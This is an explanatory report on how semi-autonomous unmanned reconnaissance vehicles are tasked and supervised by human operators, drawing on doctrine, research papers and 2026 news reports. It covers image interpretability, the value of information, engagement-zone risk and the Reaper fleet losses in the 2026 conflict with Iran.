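# Human supervision of semi-autonomous unmanned vehicles in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance

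## How a semi-autonomous reconnaissance mission is run and supervised

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information about an adversary or an area and making it useful to commanders. Armed forces use unmanned vehicles for part of this collection in the air, on land and at sea. Many of these vehicles are semi-autonomous, meaning they carry out parts of the task without continuous human steering but depend on people for goals, approvals and sometimes rescue. The operator assigns tasks to the vehicle, monitors it and corrects it during the mission. The commander sets the mission's purpose and acceptable risk, and is accountable for both.

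A semi-autonomous reconnaissance mission has three competing goals: to answer the question that prompted it (intelligence yield), to bring the vehicle and its sensors home (asset preservation), and to keep the adversary from learning that a vehicle was there, whose it was, what it was looking for or how it works (secrecy).

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), a doctrine note, describes surveillance as systematic observation of places, people or objects, and reconnaissance as a mission to get specific information for a specific purpose. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023), ISR activities produce information and data, which a longer process of analysis turns into intelligence. A vehicle can therefore return with full recorders but without the answer the mission was meant to provide.

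### One mission, from question to answer

Suppose a commander wants to know whether an adversary has moved missile launchers onto a particular headland in the past two days. British doctrine divides the work of finding out into tasking, collecting, processing, exploiting and disseminating, and allows these steps to overlap or be done out of order.

**Tasking.** An intelligence request goes to the staff officers who manage collection. They check that nobody has already answered it, that it is limited to a specific place and time, and that it has a clear outcome. They would accept "Are there launchers on this headland?" but not "Keep an eye on the coast". Then they rank it against other requests. There are rarely enough vehicles, so they set a priority threshold and leave requests below it unmet, although an aircraft flying to an important target may photograph a few lesser ones on the way.

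Next they match sensors to the target. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a tank as its example: a camera can photograph it, an infrared sensor can detect its heat, a radio receiver can pick up its transmissions, one kind of radar can find it when it is moving, and another can image it when it is parked. Much the same sensors can be used for a launcher. The orders then state what the unit must achieve and let the unit choose the method. They also include the commander's "risk envelope", the limits within which collection may take place. These limits take account of danger to the vehicle, and may also cover the risk of escalation or discovery.

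**Route planning.** People decide where and when to look, which backup communications to use, and what everyone does if a vehicle drops out. Software can work out much of the path. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement in a self-driving car and says that unmanned aircraft have the same components, with flight in place of driving. A perception system locates the vehicle and tracks what is around it. A mission planner computes the overall route, a behavioural planner makes local decisions (for a car, whether to proceed through a junction), and a trajectory planner turns each decision into an exact path. A controller then adjusts the throttle and steering to follow that path.

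**Transit.** *MQ-9 Reaper*, a U.S. Air Force fact sheet with inventory figures from January 2025, describes an armed aircraft used mainly to collect intelligence. A ground station at the forward airfield handles its take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a crew in the continental United States controls the rest of the flight by satellite. If the link fails, the Reaper can fly itself to a preprogrammed area and stay there until the crew regains control, according to *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022).

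During collection, the aircraft holds its pattern near the headland while a person points the sensor and judges whether the picture is good enough. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems and found that operators try to keep collection quality above a certain level, and watch for it slipping, rather than maximise it. The task may change in mid-flight if an urgent request arrives over secure chat. A manager with the authority to redirect the aircraft weighs the request against the commander's priorities. If an air-defence radar on the headland switches on, the aircraft may be inside an engagement zone, the region in which a given weapon could hit it, and a person or the automation must decide whether it stays.

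An aircraft can also be lost on the return leg. On 9 April 2026 the U.S. Navy lost an MQ-4C Triton, a maritime surveillance aircraft worth about $240 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Ta Nea's *Πώς χάθηκε αμερικανικό αεροσκάφος εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων εν μέσω εκεχειρίας* (2026) reconstructed the flight from public tracking data. The aircraft had finished a three-hour patrol and started back towards its base in Sicily, then turned sharply towards Iran and dropped from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in about 15 minutes. Accounts differ on whether it was transmitting the code for a lost control link or for a general emergency. The Navy confirmed the crash within days but withheld the location and gave no cause.

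**Analysis.** The sensor delivers raw data. Analysts say what it shows and how confident they are, and put it in context. In the British note's example, an observer sees a tank driving south, knows that friendly troops are one kilometre further south, and concludes that the tank is advancing on them and is already within range. On the headland, the image might show four long wheeled vehicles under netting. In most of the arrangements described here, a person judges whether those are launchers and whether that answers the commander's question. The reply often leads to another task.

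### The crew, and what changes when it supervises

The Reaper's basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and radar. According to Flakus (2022), in the Naval War College paper *Use of Large Unmanned Vehicles in Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, the Triton needs four aviators at the ground station, plus a separate team of specialists to analyse the intelligence collected.

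Cook and Smallman sort the work into the roles of vehicle operator, sensor operator and mission commander, and note that one person sometimes fills two of them. (A mission commander runs a single sortie and is usually well below the commander who asked the question.)

A remote pilot watches the picture, moves the stick and corrects continually, while a supervisor acts at longer intervals. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the U.S. Army, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) adopt the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of what a supervisor does: plan the task, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the outcome. How much monitoring and intervention a mission needs depends on the quality of the planning and instructions.

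The limits of the communication link push crews towards supervising the vehicle rather than controlling it manually. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), which summarises the work of a NATO group on human factors, describes three such limits. Signals can take too long to arrive for a remote operator to keep the vehicle steady. Limited bandwidth and sensor coverage give the operator a "keyhole perspective", which may lead to wrong decisions. The link can also drop out, leaving the operator unable to see or respond to unexpected events. The vehicle therefore has to keep itself stable and on course. However, the operator's manual skills fade under this arrangement, and in an emergency, an operator who has mostly been watching may suddenly have too much to do at once.

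### Consent, exception and the loop

Under *management by consent*, the automation proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. For example, if the aircraft detects a new radar ahead and works out a detour, it displays the detour but keeps to the old route until the operator accepts. Under *management by exception*, the automation acts unless the operator objects. In the same situation, the aircraft displays the detour, gives the operator perhaps twenty seconds to refuse, and turns if the operator has not refused.

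The difference is clearest when the operator does not respond. The aircraft then keeps heading for the radar under management by consent, but turns away under management by exception and may miss the picture it was sent to take. The operator may be silent because they agree, are distracted or have lost the link, and the system cannot always distinguish between these causes. Which arrangement is more cautious depends on which default would do more harm.

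People also describe operators as "in the loop" or "on the loop". In the stricter usage, a process cannot continue without the person in the loop. For example, the camera records a building only after the sensor operator has selected it. A person on the loop watches a process that runs by itself and can step in, as when the aircraft sweeps a stretch of coast and turns its camera to each ship it finds, while the operator watches and occasionally redirects it. The operator is therefore in the loop for a decision under management by consent, and on the loop under management by exception. Some writers use the terms more loosely. When Draper and colleagues write that operators will always be "in the loop in some fashion", they mean any human involvement at all, so it is worth checking which sense a document intends.

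### Why one autonomy level for a whole vehicle misleads

Engineers have long graded automation on a scale. The one that Chen and colleagues reproduce from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman and others has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves (management by consent). At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts (management by exception). From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the operator afterwards.

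The scale rates individual decisions, so a single number, even an average, cannot describe a vehicle that makes many kinds of decision. The same 2000 paper divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On the headland mission, the aircraft might hold its altitude at level 10, propose detours around radars at level 5, and leave identifying launchers entirely to people.

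Orca, a very large undersea vehicle that the U.S. Navy has been developing, must navigate by itself with little or no contact during the voyage. In navigation, it is among the most autonomous vehicles in any fleet. Yet Flakus expected in 2022 that specialists ashore would need weeks or months to analyze its sound recordings, a skill that takes years to learn. The commander decides before departure how the vehicle will respond to a detection.

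Cook and Smallman built their interviews around this point. They drew up a grid of tasks (monitor, detect, assess and decide, for the vehicle, its surroundings, the sensor and so on) and asked 13 specialists to mark for each task, today and about twenty years ahead, how much of it should fall to automation. For spotting faults in the vehicle, the steps ran like this:

| Setting | What happens when a reading goes out of range |
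| --- | --- |
| Fully human | The operator watches the readings and finds the fault |
| Human delegated | Software flags every such reading; the operator sorts them |
| Human supervised | Software flags a selection; the operator approves or dismisses each one (close to consent) |
| Nearly autonomous | Software decides which matter; the operator has a limited time to dismiss them (close to exception) |
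| Fully autonomous | Software decides; the operator cannot review the choice |

Going function by function also has a weakness, because functions interfere with each other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous car with three sensible parts: a planner that draws the path, a safety system that brakes when the car strays from the path and gets too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller that turns the wheel only slowly at low speed, to protect the mechanism. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the slow steering made the car stray, the safety system braked, and the lower speed restricted the steering further. The car could end up stuck, stuttering in the middle of a junction. An operator who fully understood each part might still not have predicted this.

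### Air, ground and sea

Steering is comparatively easy to automate in the air because there are few obstacles, but events move fast and an aircraft cannot stop to wait for advice. The MQ-9 Reaper cruises at 230 miles per hour and can fly for 27 hours, or 34 in the extended-range model, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. The Triton can stay up for more than 24 hours and has a range of 8,200 nautical miles. Both normally keep a satellite link, which leaves the operator free to manage the sensor, the airspace and the threat as they change. The Triton is the clearest current example of the type. Yaylali's *NATO to add up to five Northrop Grumman Triton drones* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the alliance would take up to five for maritime surveillance. The commitment was then a letter of intent signed by four nations, according to Seapower Magazine's *NATO Signals Intent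 to Expand Maritime ISR Capability* (2026), which reprints a press release.

Ground vehicles, by contrast, are slow and can stop if they lose contact, but their software has to recognise ditches, walls and soft soil before the wheels reach them. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. Operators tend to step in for driving problems, often while doing something else. Chen and colleagues report a 2009 experiment in which people worked a gunner's station, answered messages, and either drove a ground robot by hand or oversaw one that drove itself part of the time. Doing several complex tasks at once overloaded them, and their performance dropped. When the robot could do some of its own driving, they could focus on the harder tasks and step in only when necessary.

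Undersea vehicles are slower still. Orca derives from Boeing's Echo Voyager, which has a range of 6,500 nautical miles, a top speed of 8 knots and a best speed of 2.5 to 3 knots. The Reaper cruises at about 25 times that top speed. Flakus calculates that the trip from Avacha Bay, home of Russia's Pacific Fleet, back to Guam would take between 13 and 40 days. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and coming up to transmit can give the vehicle away, so it is out of contact for most of the voyage. Flakus would therefore have the commander decide beforehand whether the vehicle, on hearing a particular submarine, should report at once, release a buoy that reports after the vehicle has left, or record the contact and carry on. The choice would depend on whether the submarine is an immediate danger, a matter of interest or part of the background. With no one aboard to make repairs, a small fault may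 also mean a long trip back to port.

Surface vessels can use radio more easily than underwater vehicles because their antennas stay above the water. The medium-sized unmanned vessel the Navy was developing in 2022 was meant to collect electronic signals, do some of the initial processing on board and send the results to analysts on other ships or ashore. In principle, its supervisors could follow the mission as it happens, much as an aircraft's crew does.

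### Going closer

The UK Ministry of Defence ranks what a sensor can achieve, from detecting that something is there, to recognising it as a motor vehicle, to classifying it as a car, to identifying its make and model. It notes that range can affect which level a sensor reaches. From far out to sea, the sensors on the aircraft in the example may show only that something large is parked on the headland. Closer in, its camera may show whether the object is a launcher or a lorry.

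Flying closer also brings the aircraft within sight and reach of the launchers' own defences. For high-threat areas, the doctrine prefers long-range systems that collect from outside the threat's reach, which works if their sensors provide enough detail to answer the question. Going closer usually reveals more but also exposes the vehicle more, so on many missions somebody has to decide how much extra risk the extra information is worth. The exceptions include radio receivers, which may collect plenty from far away, and cloudy conditions, in which a nearer camera may be no more useful than a distant one.

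## Intelligence yield: what a mission is meant to gain

Intelligence yield is how far a mission gets toward answering the question that prompted it. The headland mission has made progress if it gives an analyst good grounds to answer "yes", "no" or "probably not" about the launchers.

Staffs find it easier to count square kilometres photographed, hours flown or terabytes recorded than to measure the intelligence gained. Those figures help them schedule aircraft and crews, but all of them can rise without making the answer to an intelligence question any more certain. Haugh and Leonard's *Improving Outcomes*, an article on assessing ISR, describes a "seemingly insatiable appetite" for ISR among the U.S. military's combatant commands. Yet RAND, a research organisation, reported that the U.S. Air Force had no consistent, quantitative and empirically grounded way to assess the value of its airborne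 ISR.

Suppose an aircraft films the headland's coast road for ten hours, and the video is sharp enough for analysts to identify every lorry. But any launchers would be in the woods on the far side, so analysts learn nothing about them and the intelligence yield is zero.

Suppose last week's imagery showed a launcher in a clearing, and today's aircraft gets one hazy frame of that clearing from far away. An analyst could not tell a launcher from a fuel truck in this frame, but can see that the clearing is empty. The launcher has therefore moved, though the frame doesn't show where. The poor frame was good enough to establish the move because the analysts already knew where to look and what had been there.

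Some questions can only be answered by filming for a long time. If the question were whether anything leaves the headland by road today, ten hours of video showing an empty road would answer it completely, and no single frame could. But a mission can answer its question in full without improving any decision, because the commander might do the same thing whatever the video showed.

### What an analyst can recognise, and from how far away

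The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) grades images from 0 (unusable) to 9 according to what a trained analyst could do with them. The *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* by the IRARS Committee, the U.S. body that maintained the scale, sorts these tasks into detecting an object, distinguishing between two types of object, and identifying an object's type from details visible in the image alone.

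The table gives military examples from the IRARS Committee's list for visible-light images. The middle column shows the approximate width of ground that one pixel covers (the ground sampling distance), from Mazz (2022), *Modeling Space-Based Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR) in Combat Simulations*, a U.S. Army report.

| NIIRS level | Ground covered by one pixel | Example task |
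| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5–4.5 m | Detect whether support vehicles are present at a mobile missile base |
| 4 | 1.2–2.5 m | Identify wheeled vehicles in a group by general type |
| 5 | 0.75–1.2 m | Distinguish a mobile missile launcher from its support vans at a known base |
| 6 | 0.40–0.75 m | Identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized lorry |
| 7 | 0.20–0.40 m | Identify ladders and vents on an electronics van |

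The level 5 task applies only to vehicles without camouflage, so the netting on the headland could make the task impossible even if the image is sharp enough. Decoys also make the task harder. Telling a tank from a three-dimensional decoy is a level 7 task in the lists collected in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*.

A rating describes what an analyst could see in an image of that quality if the object were there. The IRARS Committee calls this the image's "information potential". An image of an empty field can be rated level 8, so a high average rating doesn't show that a mission had a high yield.

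For a given camera, the ground covered by one pixel grows in proportion to the distance from the target. Valenzuela and Reyes (2019), in *Comparative Study of the Different Versions of the General Image Quality Equation*, set out the formulas that engineers use to predict a rating. In most versions, the part that depends on distance is:

NIIRS level = constant − 3.32 × log₁₀(ground sampling distance) + terms for sharpness and noise

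Doubling the distance doubles the sampling distance. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30, and 3.32 × 0.30 is about 1, so this lowers the image rating by about one level.

Mazz reproduces an example from the satellite company Maxar that shows how pixel size limits what an analyst can learn about a target. With 1-metre pixels, the analyst can detect two possible vehicles. At 70 centimetres the analyst can classify them as potentially armoured, at 50 centimetres recognise them as howitzers, and at 30 centimetres identify the type of howitzer. In clear air, an imaginary aircraft camera whose pixels cover 30 centimetres at a distance of 15 kilometres could detect the vehicles from 50 kilometres, classify them from 35, recognise the howitzers from 25 and identify the type from 15. If the commander only needs to know whether vehicles are present, flying in from 50 kilometres to 15 adds risk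 but no intelligence yield.

These predictions have a standard error of about 0.3 of a level. In work he describes as unfinished, Mazz calculates that an image with a predicted rating of 6.0 gives only an even chance of doing a level 6.0 task. For a 95% chance, a planner would need a predicted rating of about 6.5, which means taking the image from roughly 70% of the original distance. For the imaginary camera, that is about 18 kilometres instead of 25.

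Viewing angle also matters, but the formulas differ in how they treat it. The version made for satellites lowers the rating as the view becomes more slanted, because each pixel covers more ground. At 30 degrees above the horizontal, the rating is about half a level lower than when looking straight down from the same distance. An earlier version, released for unmanned aircraft, assumes a very low angle and doesn't lower the rating for it, because an object's vertical detail matters most at that angle. Valenzuela and Reyes suggest that objects are easier to interpret from the side than from above. A side view of the headland could show a launcher's profile well if no trees blocked it.

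Haze weakens the contrast between a target and its background, and thick cloud blocks visible and infrared cameras. Mazz reports that when observers record 50% cloud cover, a satellite still has about a 75% chance of a clear view, because people tend to overestimate cloud. In his example, a blocked view has a 70% chance of still being blocked 16 minutes later. An aircraft can sometimes fly under the cloud instead of waiting, though this may bring it closer to the adversary's weapons.

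### What an answer is worth to the commander

According to Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War*, Ronald Howard of Stanford University invented a way to calculate the value of information in 1966. An observation's decision value is how much it improves the result of a decision, on average.

Suppose the commander must send supply ships either past the headland or around it. The staff rate the detour as a loss of 20 points, sailing past working launchers as a loss of 100, and sailing past an empty headland as no loss. Before any flight, they put the chance of working launchers at 30%. Sailing past then has an expected loss of 30 points (30% of 100), so the commander takes the detour and accepts the loss of 20.

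If a flight always showed correctly whether launchers were present, the ships could detour only when they were. The expected loss would fall from 20 points to 6 (30% of 20), so the flight would be worth 14 points.

An image taken from further away might lead analysts to the right answer only 80% of the time, whether or not launchers are there. The analysts would report launchers in 38% of cases, some of them false alarms, and each report would send the ships on the detour. In another 6% of cases, they would miss launchers and the ships would sail into them. The expected loss is 13.6 points (38% of 20, plus 6% of 100), which makes the more distant flight worth 6.4 points.

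| Chance of launchers before the flight | Expected cost with no flight | With an answer that is right 80% of the time | With an answer that is always right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 20 | 13.6 | 6 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 1 |

When the initial chance of launchers is only 5%, the commander would sail past if there were no flight. If the 80% image then seemed to show launchers, the chance would rise to about 17%, and sailing past would have an expected loss of about 17 points, still less than the detour. The image would be worth nothing because the ships would sail past whatever it showed, even though an equally accurate image was worth 6.4 points in the other case. Planning software that measures information by entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, would still assign it some value. An answer that was always right would be worth 4 points, because it could change the commander's decision.

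Timing also matters, since an answer that arrives after the ships have sailed is worth nothing to this decision. In *Valuing Persistent ISR Resources*, Levitt, Leister and colleagues value information that people can act on, delivered when and where they need it without overloading them. In *Value-Based Control of the Observation-Decision Process*, McEneaney, Oran and Cavender propose comparing possible sensor tasks by their value to the combat operation, adjusted for the cost of sensing.

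The numbers are hard to find. Somebody has to put delay and damage on one scale and estimate the chance of launchers before looking, and small changes in these figures can reverse the result. At a 5% chance, the 80% image would start to have value if the detour counted as a loss of 15 points instead of 20. A deeper objection is that much surveillance doesn't serve any single decision. The UK Ministry of Defence describes ISR as support for commanders' understanding, and a month spent learning the normal traffic on a coast may help with decisions that nobody has yet thought of. Such understanding has decision value in principle, but nobody can calculate it until those decisions are known. The method works best for a specific request tied to a pending decision.

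### What soldiers said about purpose and skill

In *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece (2014) asked people who had used ISR on deployment what went wrong with it. Bakdash, of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, interviewed 14 soldiers, four of them alone and the rest in groups of two or four, in sessions lasting from 20 minutes to two and a half hours. He asked everyone a standard set of questions about requesting ISR, the limits of sensors, and when ISR did or didn't work, then followed up on their answers. The researchers sorted the results into nine general gaps.

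Soldiers reported that they very rarely found useful intelligence without prior information to guide the search, and compared finding something important by chance to finding a "needle in a haystack". The hazy image of the clearing was likewise useful only because somebody knew what to look for.

The soldiers also saw large differences between drone operators. Some experts kept their aircraft in the air longer and brought back better information, for example by flying sweeping circles instead of staying directly above the area. Bakdash and colleagues think operator skill also affects how relevant the information is and how likely the adversary is to detect the aircraft. They suggest that ability, training and experience explain the differences, but call this speculation.

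Other problems reduced yield before or after the flight. Some soldiers admitted they didn't know sensor capabilities they were supposed to know, which can lead them to request too much or too little. An official request could take up to two weeks, so some soldiers made informal arrangements, which they called "drug deals," that could get them an aircraft within minutes. Highly classified results might never reach lower-level units, because lowering the classification could take weeks or months.

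The evidence is thin because it consists of what 14 people remembered, and those interviewed in groups may have influenced each other. Bakdash and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of self-reports and say they chose breadth over depth, but they don't say how many soldiers raised each gap. Most of the 14 had worked on intelligence staffs and none was listed as a drone pilot, so the comments on operator skill come mainly from people who received the pictures.

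The adversaries were insurgents who often communicated by mobile phone, a very different setting from a coast with air-defence radars. The finding about purpose probably applies there too, because an aircraft with only minutes near a threat has even less time to search at random. The finding about flight paths is less certain to apply, because a sweeping circle that improves the picture could also take the aircraft into an engagement zone.

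### When the question is clear enough to automate

How clearly a mission's question is defined may also show when people can leave collection to a machine. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, proposes judging this by an operation's "understanding-to-data ratio". The ratio is high when a small amount of specific data is enough to answer a well-defined question. In missile defence, his leading example, a few radar returns are enough to show an incoming missile because the designers decided in advance what those returns would mean. The ratio is low when the questions are open or changing and the data is plentiful, as when a drone films whatever may turn out to matter. Schaffner would automate high-ratio operations and keep people closely involved in low-ratio ones.

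He illustrates the idea with home security. A contact sensor detects only whether a window has opened, and can call for help by itself. Using a camera to report deliveries takes more preparation, because the owner must first decide which doors count and point a camera at each. A guard needs only a vague instruction to keep an eye on the place. Collecting more data therefore makes automation harder unless people also understand the problem better.

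Schaffner concedes that nobody has a good way to measure understanding, so the ratio serves as a checklist. His claim that artificial intelligence could not begin to make sense of open-ended scenes in the foreseeable future is also out of date, since current models can describe many scenes that nobody programmed them to recognise. It is still necessary, though, to decide which facts about a scene matter.

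The idea works poorly when a target's significance changes during the mission. Suppose software correctly counts four launchers on the headland. An hour later, they join a column of civilian lorries and drive towards a ferry. The count is still correct, but the commander now needs to know whether the launchers are withdrawing, moving to a new firing position or hiding among civilians. The ratio has dropped from high to low, although the camera and the target are the same. A planner who had calculated it before take-off would have automated the collection and had no warning of the change.

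Schaffner does recognise that the problem a system is meant to solve rarely stays constant throughout its life. He also makes it a condition of automation that the system should need little feedback while it collects, which a mobile aircraft with changeable tasks would often fail to meet. But a planner still needs a way to notice during the flight that the problem has changed. On this mission, the software could keep counting by itself as long as it alerted the operator when a launcher moved or other vehicles joined it. The operator could then decide whether the count was still the right thing to collect.

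## Asset preservation: what is lost when a vehicle is lost

If an air-defence unit shoots down the aircraft watching the headland, the commander loses the aircraft's monetary value, the intelligence it would have collected later, and fleet capacity that may be hard to replace. The loss may also have a political effect. These four consequences can differ greatly in size, and people arguing about whether a vehicle is worth risking often consider only one of them.

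Even the price of a vehicle is hard to establish. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* (April 2026) cites prices for the MQ-9 Reaper including $16 million from an Air Force contract announcement and $28 million from a congressional report. Turan's *US military loses roughly 25% of Reaper drone fleet in Iran war* (August 2026) cites a Washington Post figure of $30 million to $50 million, depending on equipment. The cost of a loss also depends on what the owner buys as a replacement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated all U.S. equipment losses against Iran up to 1 August at between $1.9 billion and $3.3 billion, depending on the Pentagon's replacement plans.

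Losing a vehicle also means losing the intelligence it would have collected on later flights. The staff who manage collection will cover the next important target by taking an aircraft from a less important request, so the commander loses whatever now falls below the priority threshold. That may be a routine photograph in a large fleet, but in a fleet of four it may be surveillance of the headland. Each further loss forces the staff to drop a more important request, so a vehicle in a small fleet can be worth much more than its price.

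The political effect of losing a vehicle can range from nothing to war. The adversary may also recover and study the wreck, compromising secrecy.

### Engagement zones and their uncertain edges

The shape of a missile's engagement zone depends on the vehicle's heading, because the vehicle keeps moving while the missile is in flight, though maps often show the zone as a circle around the launcher. Stagg, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Interception-Driven Inverse Reachability for Engagement Zone Construction*, set out the standard geometry for a missile that is faster than its target and has a limited range. Suppose the missile can fly 40 kilometres and the aircraft is a quarter as fast, so it covers 10 kilometres during the missile's full flight. An aircraft flying straight towards the launcher enters the zone 50 kilometres out, while one flying directly away leaves it at 30. At 45 kilometres,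 whether the aircraft is inside the zone depends only on its heading.

The planner often doesn't know where the launcher is, only which area could hide one. A cautious planner can mark every point at which a missile launched from anywhere in that area could catch the vehicle. A vehicle outside this worst-case zone is safe if the launcher really is in the area and the missile flies no further than the planner assumed. But the less the planner knows about the launcher's position, the larger the zone becomes. The imaginary camera in the previous section had to be within 25 kilometres to recognise its target. If a missile with a 40-kilometre range might be anywhere on the headland, every point within 25 kilometres of the target is inside the zone, and a crew that always stayed outside could never recognise the target.

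For vehicles that can accept some risk, Stagg and colleagues replace the sharp boundary with a probability. If the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the suspect area, and a missile could reach the aircraft from a quarter of that area, the aircraft has a 25% chance of being within reach. To bring it down, the launcher's crew must also notice it, decide to fire, and hit. If they would notice and fire 40% of the time and hit with 20% of their shots, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2% (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2). All three numbers are estimates, and the adversary can change the second by changing the crew's orders.

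Assuming that a launcher is equally likely to be anywhere is also a guess, since launchers need roads and cover. Even a good guess goes out of date, because a launcher that drives for two hours at 40 kilometres per hour may be 80 kilometres away, and its zone moves with it.

The vehicle's own sensors only partly solve this. They can detect a radar when it switches on, but a heat-seeking missile needs no radar of its own, so a radar warning receiver may give no warning. An operator with an empty threat display can't tell whether there is no launcher nearby or one that is not emitting radar signals.

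Losing a vehicle can itself produce intelligence, because an interception shows that a launcher was within range. Stagg and colleagues simulate sending "sacrificial" vehicles to gain this intelligence so that more valuable ones can fly shorter safe routes. The tactic makes sense only if the owner can spare the vehicles.

### How small risks add up

An operator who accepts a 2% risk expects the vehicle to come home 98 times out of 100. That sounds prudent on any given night, but the risk recurs on every sortie. If p is the chance of loss per sortie, the chance of surviving n sorties is:

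survival = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2% and n at 50, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Half the vehicles are gone by the 35th sortie.

| Chance of loss per sortie | Surviving 10 sorties | Surviving 50 sorties | Surviving 100 sorties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 1% |

Approving fifty sorties per vehicle at this level of risk results in the loss of two-thirds of the fleet, even though nobody chooses that outcome when approving a single sortie. The operator sees only one aircraft on one night, so somebody else has to track the cumulative risk to the fleet.

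The formula assumes that the risk is the same for every vehicle on every sortie. Suppose half the vehicles face a 4% risk of loss on every sortie and the other half face none. The average risk is still 2%, but about 56% of the fleet survives 50 sorties, because all the losses fall on the half at risk. The risk may also rise if the adversary learns the routes, or fall if crews learn where the launchers are.

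### The Reaper losses of 2026

The United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026, and public counts of U.S. Reaper losses rose for months.

| Date in 2026 | Reapers lost | Basis of the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | at least 16 | News reports of aircraft downed over Iran |
| May | 24 | Congressional Research Service list |
| July | about 30 | A U.S. defence official, speaking of aircraft Iran had downed |
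| 13 August | at least 45 | Three U.S. officials, through the Washington Post |
| 5 October | 45 | Updated Congressional Research Service list |

The April count comes from Task & Purpose, the May count from Stars and Stripes (2026), and the July count from The Jerusalem Post. The Congressional Research Service took its October figure of 45 from a press article dated 13 August, so the October entry is not official confirmation of the August one. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) explains that the research service works from open sources and has no access to classified damage assessments.

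Fleet size is the closest thing to an independent check on the public list of losses. Turan reports that the Air Force had about 165 Reapers and the Marine Corps had 20 before the war. In May, Lieutenant General David Tabor told the Senate that the number had fallen to about 135. If he meant the Air Force's aircraft, about 30 had left the fleet by then, when the public list had only 24. Routine retirements or unannounced losses could explain the gap.

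The "quarter of the fleet" that was lost is 45 out of 185 Reapers. Business Today's *Pentagon faces $1.3 billion blow* reports that the Marine Corps lost none, so the Air Force lost about 27% of its own.

Iran didn't shoot down all 45 MQ-9 Reapers. An official told the Post that an unspecified number crashed after operators lost their communication links, and TechRadar's *$1.3 billion lost as 45 US MQ-9 Reaper drones were decimated* reports that Iranian strikes destroyed some on U.S. bases. Neither the Post's total nor the Congressional Research Service list separates the losses by cause, so the number shot down remains unknown. The cause matters for asset preservation because a more cautious route can't save an aircraft parked on an airfield.

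The total also can't be attributed to reconnaissance alone, because the Reapers were attacking targets as well. The EurAsian Times (2026) quotes General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, telling a House committee that they had made "many, many strikes". According to the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS, about 12 Reaper patrols ran at once at the height of the campaign, finding and attacking moving targets such as missile launchers.

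That figure gives a very rough estimate of the loss rate. Twelve aircraft in the air around the clock for the campaign's first 40 days would make 480 aircraft-days. Sixteen losses over Iran would be one for every 30 aircraft-days, or about 3.3% per day. Since 12 was the peak number in the air, the real rate may well have been higher. If each sortie lasted a day, fewer than one aircraft in five would survive 50 sorties at that rate.

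### The argument that unmanned vehicles are expendable

The case for treating these vehicles as expendable rests on four premises:

1. Nobody is aboard, so a loss kills and captures no crew.
2. The owner can afford the vehicle's price.
3. The owner can replace the vehicle before its absence does much harm.
4. Losing a machine has little political effect.

If all four hold, the commander can send the vehicle wherever the intelligence is worth the money.

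The best-supported difference between losing an unmanned vehicle and losing a crewed aircraft is that nobody has to rescue a crew. Speaking to Task & Purpose, Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general who oversaw drone pilots, advised commanders to "send in the MQ-9s every day, twice on Sunday", referring to the MQ-9 Reaper drone. President Trump said that the rescue of an F-15E airman in April involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. U.S. forces also lost two MC-130J transports, each worth over $100 million, in that operation.

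This shows that it is better to risk a drone than a crewed aircraft on the same mission, but not that the mission is worth risking one. Sending the Reaper spared no crew if the alternative was to send nothing, or to take a poorer picture from further away. An attack that destroys Reapers on the ground also endangers the people who work beside them at the forward airfield.

Whether a Reaper is expensive depends on the comparison. At $16 million, it costs far less than a $240 million Triton. At $50 million, it costs more than an F-15E, which Task & Purpose prices at $31 million in 1998 dollars. At either price, it costs far more than a missile that could destroy it. TechRadar puts Iran's 358 air-defence missile at $20,000 to $90,000, so even 100 of them would cost less than one Reaper.

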